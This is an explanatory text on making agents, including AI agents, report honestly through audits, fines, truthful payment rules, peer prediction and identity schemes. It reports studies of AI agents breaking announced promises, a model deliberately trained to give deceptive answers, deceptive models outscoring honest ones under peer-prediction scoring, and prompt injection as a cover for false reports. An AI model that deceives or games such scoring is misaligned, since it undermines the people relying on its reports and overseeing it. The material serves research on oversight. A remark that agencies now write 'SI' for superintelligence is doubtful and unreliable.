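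Even clear instructions may fail if the agent does not realize they apply to what it is doing. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents announced a move in a game and then often made a different one with a higher payoff. For most of the models, the written reasoning showed no sign that the agent had noticed it was breaking a promise. The written reasoning may be incomplete, but an agent that does not notice it is lying has no reason to consider the fine for lying.

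The company, however, can respond to a fine without knowing why its agent lies. Suppose 1% of the agent's 10,000 reports are false, and the bank exposes 4.5% of the false reports and fines the company 222 for each one it exposes. The company expects to pay about 1,000 in fines. If the lies bring it no benefit, it will spend up to that amount to eliminate them through tests, monitoring or a more reliable model. If each lie earns the company 10, the gains cancel the expected fines, and it has no financial reason to fix the agent.

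## Reports that no audit can check

An auditor can't check an agent's report of how much an hour of computing time is worth to it, because there is nothing to compare the figure with. The same is true of an agent's cost of doing a task and its opinion of another agent's work. Signatures and a tamper-evident log can show that the agent gave everyone the same report and didn't change it later, but they can't show that the report was honest.

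Larger fines don't help when an audit cannot distinguish true valuations from false ones, because agents would be fined equally often for either. The designer has to remove the gain from lying instead.

### Payments that make truth the best report

Suppose A, B and C bid for an hour on a shared machine, and the hour is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. If the winner paid its own bid, A would try to bid just above B, and could lose the hour by guessing too low. In a second-price auction, A bids 10, pays B's bid of 7 and gains 3. As in the earlier car auction, no bidder can do better than by bidding its true value, so nobody has to check whether the hour is really worth 10 to A.

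The same idea extends to more complicated decisions if each agent pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Without A, the hour would have gone to B, who values it at 7, so A pays 7. If two hours were for sale and each winner could get only one, A and B would both win and each would pay 4, because each keeps C from getting an hour. Economists call this the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, and the marginal cost payments for the broadcast are one case of it.

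### Disguised cost functions

In distributed optimisation, agents look for the decision that minimises their total cost without revealing their full cost functions. They exchange estimates over many rounds, and each agent adjusts the estimate to reduce its own cost. An agent can follow every step of the algorithm while using a false cost function. Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, warn that such manipulation "can hardly be detected", because the agent behaves exactly as an honest agent with that cost function would.

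Suppose three tenants share a thermostat. A prefers 19 degrees, B prefers 20 and C prefers 24, and each tenant's cost is the square of the difference between the actual and preferred temperatures. The total cost is lowest at 21 degrees, where the costs are 4 for A, 1 for B and 9 for C. If C acts as if it preferred 30, the algorithm settles on 23, and C's cost falls from 9 to 1.

Zhong and Angeli remove this gain with a version of the VCG rule. The agents run the algorithm once all together and once without each agent in turn, so three tenants need four runs. A trusted authority takes the median of the agents' final estimates in each run and asks the agents what each result would cost them. Let x* be the result with everybody, x₋ᵢ the result without agent i, and cⱼ(x) the cost that agent j reports for x. Agent i pays

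pᵢ = Σ cⱼ(x*) − Σ cⱼ(x₋ᵢ) + πᵢ

where both sums run over the other agents, and πᵢ is a penalty that is zero for a consistent agent. Without C, the others would choose 19.5 degrees, at a cost of 0.25 each. An honest C therefore pays 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and its total burden is 13.5. If C pretends to prefer 30, the others bear 25 at 23 degrees, so C pays 24.5 and its burden rises to 25.5.

The penalty prevents a manipulation that the extra runs make possible. C's payment depends on what A and B report for the run without C. A and B could claim a very negative cost for that run, which would raise C's payment until C preferred to stay out. Without a penalty, such threats lead to equilibria in which only one agent takes part and decides alone.

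The authority therefore checks whether a single cost function could explain an agent's messages in all the runs. This works because the method requires convex cost functions, whose graphs never fall below any of their tangents. At 21 degrees, A's cost is 4 and rises by 4 per degree, so at 19.5 degrees it cannot be less than 4 − 1.5 × 4 = −2. The true figure is 0.25, so A can understate it by at most 2.25 without a penalty. B can do the same, and together they can raise C's payment from 4.5 to 9. C would still take part, because its burden of 18 is less than the 20.25 it would bear at 19.5 degrees.

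Zhong and Angeli prove that, with enough rounds, no agent can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by disguising its cost function, whatever cost functions the others use. The decision also comes as close as desired to the one with the lowest true total cost. But they assume that agents choose their disguises before the start and otherwise run the algorithm as prescribed, and they leave agents that adapt their lies from round to round for future work. The proof also assumes that agents avoid any risk of the penalty, which excludes those willing to accept it for the chance to do harm.

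In a simulation, four electric vehicles coordinated their charging over a day. Each did best by using its true cost function, and one that understated its costs to harm the others lost more than they did. The vehicles could misstate only two numbers in a known formula, so the simulation illustrates the proof but gives little evidence about more inventive cheating.

### Paying for agreement

The VCG rule works because its payments build on agents' interest in the decision. A student who marks a classmate's essay gains nothing from a correct mark, and so has no such interest. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead pays agents according to how their reports relate to other agents' reports on the same item.

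Suppose half the essays are good. Reading an essay carefully takes effort worth 0.1 and lets a marker judge it correctly 80% of the time. In the simplest version, two markers each receive 1 if their marks match. If both read carefully and report honestly, their marks match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and each nets 0.58. A marker who guesses while the other reads gets only 0.5, so honest work is an equilibrium. But if both write "good" on every essay without reading, their marks always match and each gets 1, so neither can do better by starting to read.

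Later mechanisms subtract the agreement that would arise by chance. One by Shnayder and colleagues (2016) estimates chance agreement by comparing marks given to different essays. Two markers who always write "good" agree every time, whether they mark the same essay or different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Careful readers agree on the same essay 68% of the time and on different essays 50% of the time, so they score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

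Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that this correction assumes markers can observe only one thing about each essay. Markers can also see the formatting at a glance. Suppose half the essays are neat, and neatness has nothing to do with quality. Two markers who write "good" on the neat essays and "bad" on the rest will always agree on the same essay, but only half the time on different essays.

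| What both markers do | Net reward for matching | Net reward after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and report honestly | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Write "good" on everything | 1 | 0 |
| Report the formatting | 1 | 0.5 |

No correction of this kind can solve the problem in general. Gao and colleagues consider all mechanisms that use only the agents' reports and work without advance knowledge of how those reports are distributed. If a signal that takes little effort to obtain follows the same statistical pattern as careful judgement, such a mechanism has to pay the same for both, and agents who report the easier signal save the effort of judging carefully.

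### Peer prediction or spot checks

A teacher can break the tie between formatting and quality by marking some essays herself. Suppose she checks each essay with probability p, her marks are always right, and she scores markers by their agreement with her, minus the agreement expected by chance. A careful marker then scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on a checked essay, and a marker who reports only the formatting scores 0.

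If she pays a fixed sum for every unchecked essay, careful marking is worthwhile when 0.3p is at least 0.1, where p is the chance that an essay is checked. She therefore has to check at least a third of the essays, and honesty is then a marker's best choice whatever the others do.

If she uses peer prediction for the unchecked essays, the markers can still earn 0.5 on each of them by reporting the formatting. For honesty to pay them at least as well, she needs

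0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.1 ≥ 0.5(1 − p)

which means checking about 68% of the essays. Adding peer prediction has doubled her work, because it rewards the very habit that her checks are meant to discourage. To stop the formatting reports from being an equilibrium at all, she would have to check 75%.

Peer prediction pays agents based on how their reports compare with other agents' reports. Gao and colleagues prove that adding it to spot checks never reduces the number of checks needed if the peer-prediction mechanism meets one requirement. The requirement is that, if effort were no burden and nothing were checked, agents could coordinate on reporting a signal that is easy to observe, and all of them would prefer this to reporting honestly. Under natural conditions, every peer-prediction mechanism they knew of met this requirement.

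Gao and colleagues' comparison sets a high standard for peer prediction because it requires honesty to be the markers' best equilibrium. In this example, a teacher who would accept any honest equilibrium needs no checks, because a marker who expects the others to read carefully nets 0.08 by reading and nothing by reporting the formatting. The experiments Gao and colleagues cite give mixed evidence on whether people settle on honesty. In some, participants reported truthfully, but in another they coordinated on uninformative answers.

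Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues add up payments task by task and fix their size. A tournament that ranks agents often motivates them more cheaply, and larger rewards for checked tasks would reduce the number of checks. In the essay example, doubling the teacher's reward for checked essays cuts the required share of checks from 33% to 17% for spot checks alone and from 68% to 46% for the combination, so spot checks alone still require less checking in this case.

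The remaining assumption is that agents who make no effort all see the same easily observed signal. Xu and colleagues simulated 50 agents whose answers became more random as they made less effort. At a moderately high level of effort, paying agents simply for agreeing with each other motivated them better than spot-checking 60% of tasks. At low effort, peer prediction did much worse, because each agent's score depended on its peers' unreliable answers. The simulation had no easily observed signal that agents shared, and Xu and colleagues accept that such signals may still be a strong objection to peer prediction in practice. For example, people who rate AI replies can judge whether a reply sounds authoritative more easily than whether it is true.

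When workers can agree by copying a shared signal instead of doing the work, a designer who knows that signal can correct for it. Many crowd workers, for example, now copy their answers from a language model. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that the client also collect some of the model's answers and reward workers only for agreement with each other that those answers do not explain. The method reliably detected low-effort cheating on real crowdsourcing data.

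The teacher could do the same by estimating chance agreement separately for neat and untidy essays. Markers who report the formatting would then score 0, and careful readers would still score 0.18. But she would have to know that formatting was the signal the markers shared.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on questions for which no trusted answers are available. Several models answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, the "expert", estimates how likely one model's answer Aₜ is, first on its own and then after seeing another model's answer Aₛ. The model that wrote Aₛ scores

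log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ)

A model scores log 2, or about 0.69, if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, and loses the same amount if its answer lowers the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1. Each model's final score combines such comparisons with all the participants.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone shares the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers are an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. If beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for a large and varied group. However, the proof assumes that each agent has only one private answer to report or distort, an assumption that Gao and colleagues challenged. The proof therefore does not rule out coordination on a signal that takes little effort, such as a common style.

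In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

The method did best when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself and has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions. In another test, an expert with 7 billion parameters scored wrong answers slightly higher than right ones, while a direct judge of the same size did better than any of the peer prediction experts. Average scores closely tracked accuracy across mathematical topics but were almost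 unrelated to it in the humanities.

Deceptive models could also score higher than honest ones. With four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, they did so once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still mostly scored higher.

### Dividing reports between payments and audits

A market for computing time needs several of these methods at once. Only the buyer knows what an hour is worth to them, so the designer needs a payment rule like the second-price auction. Other agents can check whether a relay passed on a bid correctly and whether the winner and price are right, so the designer should use signatures and audits for these reports. A buyer's rating of a seller's work can't be checked against an exact answer, but a trusted reviewer can give a second opinion on a sample. Without such a reviewer, peer prediction may help if buyers have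 no easier signal to agree on than the quality of the work.

The payment rule also depends on the audits. If a relay changes B's bid from 7 to 9, A still wins but pays 2 too much, and A could not have prevented this by bidding differently.

Parkes and Shneidman suggest reducing the need for audits by having agents do little more than answer questions about their own preferences. An auctioneer might ask A whether it would buy the hour at 6, and then whether it would buy at 8. Consistent false answers amount to declaring a false value, which the payment rule already makes unprofitable. The auditor only has to look for inconsistent answers, such as refusing to buy at 6 and then agreeing to buy at 8.

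## What the schemes assume about keys and identities

A scheme that pays two markers for agreeing assumes they are different people. A student who registers twice can submit the same mark under both names and collect both payments without reading the essay. Audits that compare one agent's records with another's make the same assumption. Schemes that use fines assume a liar cannot escape a fine by coming back under a new name.

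Most designs cover all this in a sentence or two. Ngan and colleagues simply assume a public key infrastructure, meaning the arrangements that tie each public key to its owner. Haeberlen and colleagues also require each key pair to belong to a unique identifier, because an exposed agent could otherwise escape by taking another identity. A system that collects fines depends on six things:

- Each owner has one key, or the others can tell which keys have the same owner. Otherwise one owner can run both sides of a cross-check.
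- A trusted issuer certifies who owns each key. If it gives an impostor a certificate in the seller's name, the impostor can sign two contradictory prices and the seller will pay the fine.
- Private keys stay private. Otherwise a signature no longer shows who signed.
- Revocation works, and news of it reaches everybody. An agent that has not heard of an expulsion will go on dealing with the expelled agent.
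- The agents have a reliable way to tell when somebody signed a message. Otherwise nobody knows whether a signature came before or after the key's revocation.
- The bank can reach the owner's assets. Otherwise an exposed liar can ignore the fine.

### The stolen-key excuse

Suppose the bank confronts the dishonest relay with the relay's own signed receipt for 100 and signed quote for 120. The relay replies that a thief copied its key last week and signed the quote. The signature is valid either way, so checking it cannot show who signed. If the bank accepts the excuse, any exposed liar can use it, and some may publish their own keys to make the story credible. Always rejecting the excuse would penalize honest victims for whatever a thief signs.

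Under one workable rule, the owner is responsible for everything signed before the bank receives notice of the theft. The relay would then have no excuse, because it reported the theft only after the audit. But honest owners can also lose money under this rule. At the earlier audit rate and fine, an owner would pay about 1,000 on average if a thief signed 100 false reports before the owner noticed. Owners therefore have good reason to guard their keys and report thefts quickly.

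The bank also has to know which signatures came first. A date inside the message can't establish this, because anyone with the key can write any date. PeerReview's commitments fix the order of an agent's log entries but not their times, so somebody else would have to keep dated copies of the commitments. PeerReview needs only very loosely synchronised clocks because it uses time to decide when agents can discard old log entries, not to settle disputes about stolen keys.

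### One owner with many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack in which one participant presents itself as many. In a PeerReview network of 10,000 honest agents, an owner who adds 10,000 identities controls half the checkers. If each agent has ten checkers chosen at random, the chance that all ten belong to this owner is 1 in 1,024. About ten of the owner's identities will then have no honest checker, so the owner can cheat through them.

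An owner can cheat the storage network with only a supply of disposable names. A can again advertise 80 gigabytes it does not have and claim to hold files for D, now a second name for the same owner. When a random audit exposes D, the owner replaces it with a fresh name and rewrites A's list, so the owner loses one name to the expulsion.

Douceur asked whether agents could prevent this without a trusted authority. They could test each newcomer with a task that one machine cannot do for many identities at once. One such task is to find text that, when joined to a given random number, produces a hash ending in a set number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work of finding the text, but checking it always takes a single hash.

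The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to solve. An attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power as that machine can therefore pass as 1,000 agents. The agent that sets the puzzles also has to test all identities at the same time. If it tests them one after another, a single machine can solve the puzzles in turn and acquire any number of identities.

Agents could instead accept any newcomer that q accepted identities vouch for. But once an attacker controls q accepted identities, these can vouch for as many others as it likes. Even an attacker with one weak machine can exploit differences in timing. It presents a different identity to each group of q honest agents, one group after another, and each group vouches for the identity that it has tested. With C honest agents, the attacker obtains

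g = ⌊C/q⌋

identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 1,000 honest agents and q = 10, that is 100 identities.

Douceur concludes that a large system without a central authority cannot rule out Sybil attacks under realistic conditions. Some systems rely on one without acknowledging it. The storage system CFS, for example, identified machines partly by their Internet addresses, so it depended on ICANN, the body that coordinates the allocation of addresses. A proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have unintentionally removed much of CFS's protection against Sybil attacks.

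Appointing an authority does not fully solve the problem either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each participant gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is expensive in a large system. The authority also has to detect and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### What a cheap new name does to a fine

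Suppose an agent has posted no stake, can buy a new identity for 5 and gains 10 from a lie. If the bank exposes the lie and demands a fine of 222, the agent can abandon its identity and buy another, so the effective fine is only 5. Since the bank exposes 4.5% of lies, a lie costs the agent about 0.23 on average. Even if the bank audited every report and exposed 90% of lies, the average cost would be 4.5, which is still less than the 10 the agent gains.

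Let F be the nominal fine, k the price of a new name, S the stake that the bank already holds and V the amount by which the old name is worth more to its owner than a new one. The agent pays the fine or walks away, whichever is cheaper:

effective fine = min(F, k + S + V)

With k = 5 and V = 0, the results are:

| Stake | Effective fine | Average loss per lie | Average profit from a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
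| 0 | 5 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 55 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 217 | 222 | 10 | 0 |

The stake raises the effective fine only if the bank takes it before the agent reports and keeps it until the audits are over. If the agent can withdraw the money before then, the effective fine falls back to 5.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed what happens when names are free and nobody posts a stake. In their model, strangers meet at random and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up each name's past actions, and after every round new agents replace a share α of the existing ones.

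If names are permanent, the agents can keep each other honest by refusing to cooperate for one round with anyone who has just cheated. If names are free, a cheat takes a new one and looks like any other newcomer. Established agents therefore have to make newcomers "pay their dues" by cheating them some of the time, which makes starting again unattractive. The average payoff per round is then about

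1 − α/(2 − α)

instead of 1. If a tenth of the agents leave after each round, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where agents occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. Honest newcomers bear much of the cost, although they have done nothing wrong.

An entry fee also discourages fresh starts, but one high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest agents. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a payment matters a hundredth as much to the rich as to the poor. Cheating a cooperator gains 1, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter the rich. A poor agent that expects to stay for ten rounds gains at most 10 from taking part, so it will not join. A deposit is easier on honest agents because they get it back. But Friedman and Resnick note that a central authority then has to decide who forfeits the deposit, and that many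 Internet users distrust such authorities.

### What each remedy trusts

| Remedy | Whom the agents have to trust | What an owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | The issuer that checks applicants | Deceive or bribe the issuer |
| Deposits | Whoever holds the money and rules on forfeits | Post several deposits under different names |
| Smart cards or secure hardware | The manufacturer | Buy several devices |
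| Reputation that takes time to earn | Whoever keeps the records of past conduct | Build up spare names in advance |

PAST, an earlier storage design that Ngan and colleagues discuss, relied on smart cards. Each card signed its owner's requests to store files on other machines and tracked the space used, so other agents did not have to audit the owner's accounts. Ngan and colleagues rejected the cards because a trusted organisation would have to issue them, replace them periodically to shut out compromised ones and earn enough to cover its costs. They thought this unsuitable for a network run by its users.

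Their audits have a similar problem, because expelling a cheat achieves little if it can generate a new key at home and rejoin. Somebody has to limit the supply of identities there too. The cost of issuing cards is a weaker objection for a commercial marketplace that already charges fees. But hardware does not guarantee one identity per owner. If a device costs 50, then k is 50, and the effective fine is also 50 unless the cheat has a stake or a valuable reputation to lose.

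Reputation works through V. The publishing network Tangler, which had fewer than 30 servers, did not let new servers publish during their first month, but required them to store data for others. A server that would otherwise earn 10 a day would lose 300 by starting again, more than the nominal fine of 222. An owner could prepare by registering a spare server every month, but each spare would have to do a month's work first.

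A short waiting period offers little protection. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose an agent marketplace in which new identifiers start with little influence and gain more over several reporting periods, unless their owners post a stake or use secure hardware. They recommend hourly periods for marketplaces, so the wait could end within a day.

### AI agents that share a key

An owner can run many copies of an AI agent, and the copies may all share one key. Suppose the storage lender with 10 units of space is an AI agent running as two copies. One copy grants 5 units to a client while the other grants 8 to another client. Each copy followed the rules as far as it knew, but their signatures together prove equivocation, and the owner pays the fine.

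If the copies had separate keys and offered separate shares of the space, their owner would have many identities. The copies could then pose as independent checkers of one another unless their certificates named the owner. Keeping a single key in secure hardware would prevent a copy from taking the key elsewhere, but the copies would still need a shared record to avoid contradicting each other.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task. An identity that expires with the task limits the damage from a stolen key, but the agent then has a new identity for every task, so fines and reputation have to attach to its owner.

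It can be unclear who that owner is. Suppose a shopper hires a purchasing agent that one company built and another hosts, and the agent signs a false report. The signature identifies the key, but not whether the shopper, the builder or the host should pay. The bank could take the fine from the stake behind the key and leave the three to divide the loss by contract. Whoever posts the stake will want to limit what the agent can promise, for instance with a signed mandate for purchases of up to 50. If the agent promises 80, the seller is at fault for not reading the mandate.

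Even if nobody has stolen the key, the owner of an AI agent can blame a false report on prompt injection, in which text from a web page or e-mail causes an agent to do something its owner never wanted. The bank cannot easily tell whether the agent was manipulated this way or its owner told it to lie. Holding the owner responsible is harsh, but the owner can protect the agent better than the bank can.

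### Identity standards in late 2026

Booth and colleagues considered several existing standards for AI agents, including SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which can create and revoke identities across different systems. But they left basic questions open, such as how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. They also limited the first stage of the project to agents inside organisations, excluding the external agents from untrusted sources that the audit schemes are meant to handle.

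The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, as Galluzzo (2026) notes in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In October NIST followed it with ten principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with revocable access and a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet all ten. In November, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". (US agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI.)

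Measured against the six assumptions, the NIST work stood as follows:

| Assumption | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keys reveal a common owner | A stated aim, but with no limit on how many agents one owner can register |
| Trusted issuer | Feasible inside an organisation, which can certify its own agents; open for outside agents |
| Private keys stay private | General guidance against theft exists; managing agents' keys was an open question |
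| Revocation works | Possible with SCIM between systems that use it; open elsewhere |
| Reliable time | Not covered in the concept paper |
| Reachable assets | Not covered in the concept paper |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, was also at an early stage of work on agent identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that two of its working groups discussed the subject at a meeting in San Francisco. A third session, AUDIT, covered delegation and tracing what agents do. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic needs a working group.

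Governments may supply some of what is missing. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes a Chinese plan for a unified identity system for all AI agents and an Estonian plan to give agents digital identities. A state that registers the owners could act as a trusted issuer and collect fines, at least within its borders. The same article covers a protocol from the American Arbitration Association that lets agents find out which terms and law apply to a transaction and how to resolve a dispute. This could help a victim pursue an agent's owner, but only if the owner's identity is known.

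Naming the owner has its own drawbacks, and Flanagan asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise in which an intermediary certifies one pseudonym per person for each marketplace or forum. The method works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature reaches the letter inside, but the intermediary never sees the pseudonym written there. A cheat could not get a second certified pseudonym in the same marketplace, and nobody there would learn the cheat's identity.

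The intermediary still has to know who each applicant is, so the scheme needs an existing, reliable register of people. A bank could not pursue an anonymous owner for a fine, so it would have to hold a stake. An honest owner who lost the key could not get another pseudonym just by asking, because the intermediary could not tell whether the owner had really lost it or was trying to escape a bad record.

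## What the schemes assume about honest neighbours

Even if every key belongs to a different, known owner, two owners can agree to tell the same lie. Each audit scheme deals with this by assuming that some agents are honest, but the schemes differ in how many honest agents they need and where:

| Scheme | What it needs | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Shneidman and Parkes's routing protocol | An obedient bank, and neighbours who do not collude | Two neighbours agree on a false price, and their tables match |
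| Ngan and colleagues' storage audits | Enough honest agents to carry out the random audits | Conspirators do not report each other, so discovery takes longer |
| PeerReview | One correct checker for each faulty agent | The checkers hide the agent's faults |
| Aiyer and colleagues' backup service | Fewer than a third of each group broken or malicious | The group certifies failures that never happened |
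| EigenAI | Honest holders of two thirds of the verifiers' stake | The committee punishes an honest operator |
| SIGIL | An honest majority on each committee | The committee approves a malicious skill |

PeerReview, by Haeberlen and colleagues, needs only one honest checker to expose a dishonest agent, because a single checker with proof can convince everybody else. An honest agent needs no honest checkers, because corrupt ones cannot forge proof against it. When a committee decides by vote, an honest minority cannot overturn the result, and a dishonest majority can punish an honest agent.

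### Checkers that fail together

If 30% of agents are corrupt and would cover up a lie, the chance that an agent's three independent checkers are all corrupt is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If the checkers' corruption is perfectly correlated, for instance because one owner controls all three, the chance is 30%, the same as with one checker.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let c be the share of corrupt agents, n the number of checkers and r the probability that an agent's checkers are all honest or all corrupt together. The chance that they are all corrupt is then

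rc + (1 − r)cⁿ

With c = 0.3, this gives:

| Chance that the checkers stand or fall together | All corrupt, 3 checkers | All corrupt, 10 checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 16% | 15% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

Extra checkers reduce only the part of the risk that comes from independent corruption. PeerReview's formula for the number of checkers assumes that all corruption is independent. Suppose that in the earlier network of 10,000 agents with ten checkers each, 1% of agents each have all ten checkers run by a single company. If a tenth of these companies are corrupt, about ten agents will have no correct checker. The formula gives a one-in-a-million chance that even one agent would have none.

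Voting gives less protection even when the voters are independent. With 30% of agents corrupt, a committee of three has a corrupt majority 22% of the time.

### Two signatures on the same false record

A cross-check looks for a contradiction between two agents' records. If both agents sign the same false record, there is no contradiction to find.

*DCast* (Yu, Gibbons and Shi, 2012) gives an example of collusion in Contracts, a system for sharing live video in which viewers forward the data to each other. A viewer who receives data signs a receipt for the sender, and the receipts show how much each viewer has contributed. Viewer A can get false but validly signed receipts from a friend, B, who does not want this video, and repay the favour during another broadcast. A third friend can give B the same kind of receipts, so that A seems to have sent data to other useful contributors.

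A third observer with its own view of the network could expose the friends. One example is a relay that would have carried the data but has no record of it. An auditor who reads only the friends' logs would learn nothing new.

The designer could also make B give up a unit of its own credit with each receipt. At present B loses nothing by issuing one, whereas in the storage network a false entry used up the accomplice's own allowance. With this change, the friends could move credit between them but could not create any.

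### A bounty that splits the pair

If nobody else saw anything and the accounts balance, the bank can still try to get one partner to expose the other. Suppose A and B make a false record that ordinary audits cannot detect, and it earns them a joint gain G, which they can divide as they like. The bank offers a bounty b to whichever partner first proves that the record is false. Both partners then lose their shares of the gain, but only the other partner pays a fine F.

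B stays silent only if its share is at least b, and the same goes for A. Both conditions can hold only if G is at least 2b. The bounty therefore breaks up the pair, however they divide the money, if

b > G/2

If a false record earns two partners 20, one of them must receive 10 or less and would do better to confess for a bounty of 11. The better-paid partner, fearing this, may want to confess first. With m conspirators sharing a gain of G, the bounty only has to exceed G/m, so five agents sharing 20 would be vulnerable to a bounty just above 4.

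If ordinary audits expose the record with probability q, the value of each partner's silence falls by at least qF, so the bounty only has to exceed G/2 − qF. With q = 2% and a fine of 222, this threshold is about 5.6 instead of 10.

The fine must always be larger than the bounty, or the pair could profit by staging a lie and confessing to it. This becomes a problem when the partners expect to keep cheating. If they gain 20 per round and each round has a 95% chance of leading to another, their partnership is worth 20/0.05 = 400, and the bounty has to exceed half of that, or 200. A fine of 222 still allows such a bounty. If the chance is 99%, the bounty has to exceed 1,000, and the fine must be higher still.

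The bank also needs evidence besides the confession. Otherwise, B could sign a true record with A, "confess" that it was false and collect the bounty at A's expense. Such evidence can be hard to get, because careful conspirators do not sign messages about their plans. Sometimes the bank can at least use the confession to decide what to check. If C admits that the 80 gigabytes it supposedly stored with A do not exist, the bank can ask A for hashes of randomly chosen blocks. A could provide these if it had stored the data, but not if its disk held only 20 gigabytes.

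### How many observers an agent needs

Game theorists have studied a related question for groups without a bank, whose members meet repeatedly and can punish a cheat only by treating it worse in future. In *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring* (1996), Ben-Porath and Kahneman consider patient players who can make public announcements. They show that two observers for each player are enough to sustain practically any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it.

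Observation was free in that model. In a later paper, Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, let it cost any finite amount, so an observer may be tempted not to look. For three or more players, they divide time into segments of K periods and give each player one observer. In each segment:

1. The observer secretly picks a random period in which to look.
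2. The player secretly picks a random period in which to depart from its usual action.
3. At the end, both announce at the same moment which period they picked. The player says what it did then, and the observer says what it saw.
4. If the announcements clash, the group punishes both of them and gives the player a different observer.

Like the planted errors in Rahman's contract, the player's deliberate departure exposes an observer that only guesses, because it will sometimes guess wrong. If either the player or the observer cheats, their announcements clash with a probability of at least 1/K. The group cannot tell which one lied, so it punishes both. The punishment that hurts one most may not hurt the other much, so the group cannot always keep punishing the same pair and therefore replaces the observer. Each player thus needs one observer at a time and another in reserve.

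Longer segments reduce the average payoff lost to observation per period. In an example with two partners, each gets 1 per period if both work and 0 if both shirk. If observing reduces a partner's payoff by C and each segment lasts K periods, the partners can come within λ of the full payoff when (C + 12)/K is less than λ. With C = 3 and λ = 0.1, K must exceed 150. The partners must also be patient enough for a distant punishment to deter them.

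These results rule out gains only for a player acting alone. If the player tells its observer in advance which period it will pick and what it will do, their announcements always agree. The observer never has to look, the player can shirk the rest of the time, and the group has no reason to call in the reserve.

Where the observers are in the network matters as well as how many there are. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, considers players who see only their own payoffs, which depend on what their neighbours do. Cooperation is then possible in general if and only if no two players have the same set of neighbours. If two players do, everyone harmed when one of them cheats could equally blame the other.

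### Equilibria that survive coalitions

To deal with groups, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, study k-resilient equilibria, in which no member of a coalition of up to k agents can gain even if the whole coalition deviates together. Let s* be the prescribed conduct and s′(C) any joint plan of a coalition C. For every coalition of at most k agents and every member i, the condition is

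uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(s′(C), s*(−C))

where s*(−C) means that everyone outside the coalition follows the protocol. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1. Since no member gains, the coalition also has no profit from which to pay bribes.

Abraham and colleagues show that such equilibria exist for secret sharing, in which agents must combine their pieces of a secret, and for joint computations on private inputs. They assume that each agent would rather learn the result than not.

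Protecting against malicious agents requires a separate condition. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) calls a protocol t-immune if no group of up to t agents can make the others worse off. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium combines t-immunity with resistance to k rational colluders.

This work bears on whether agents can replace a trusted party such as the bank. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, n agents can reproduce what a trusted mediator does just by exchanging messages if

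n > 3k + 3t

The group needs at least ten members to tolerate two colluders and one malicious agent. With five or fewer, no method works in general, even with cryptography. The result covers the mediator's job of collecting reports and telling agents what to do, but somebody still has to hold the stakes and collect the fines.

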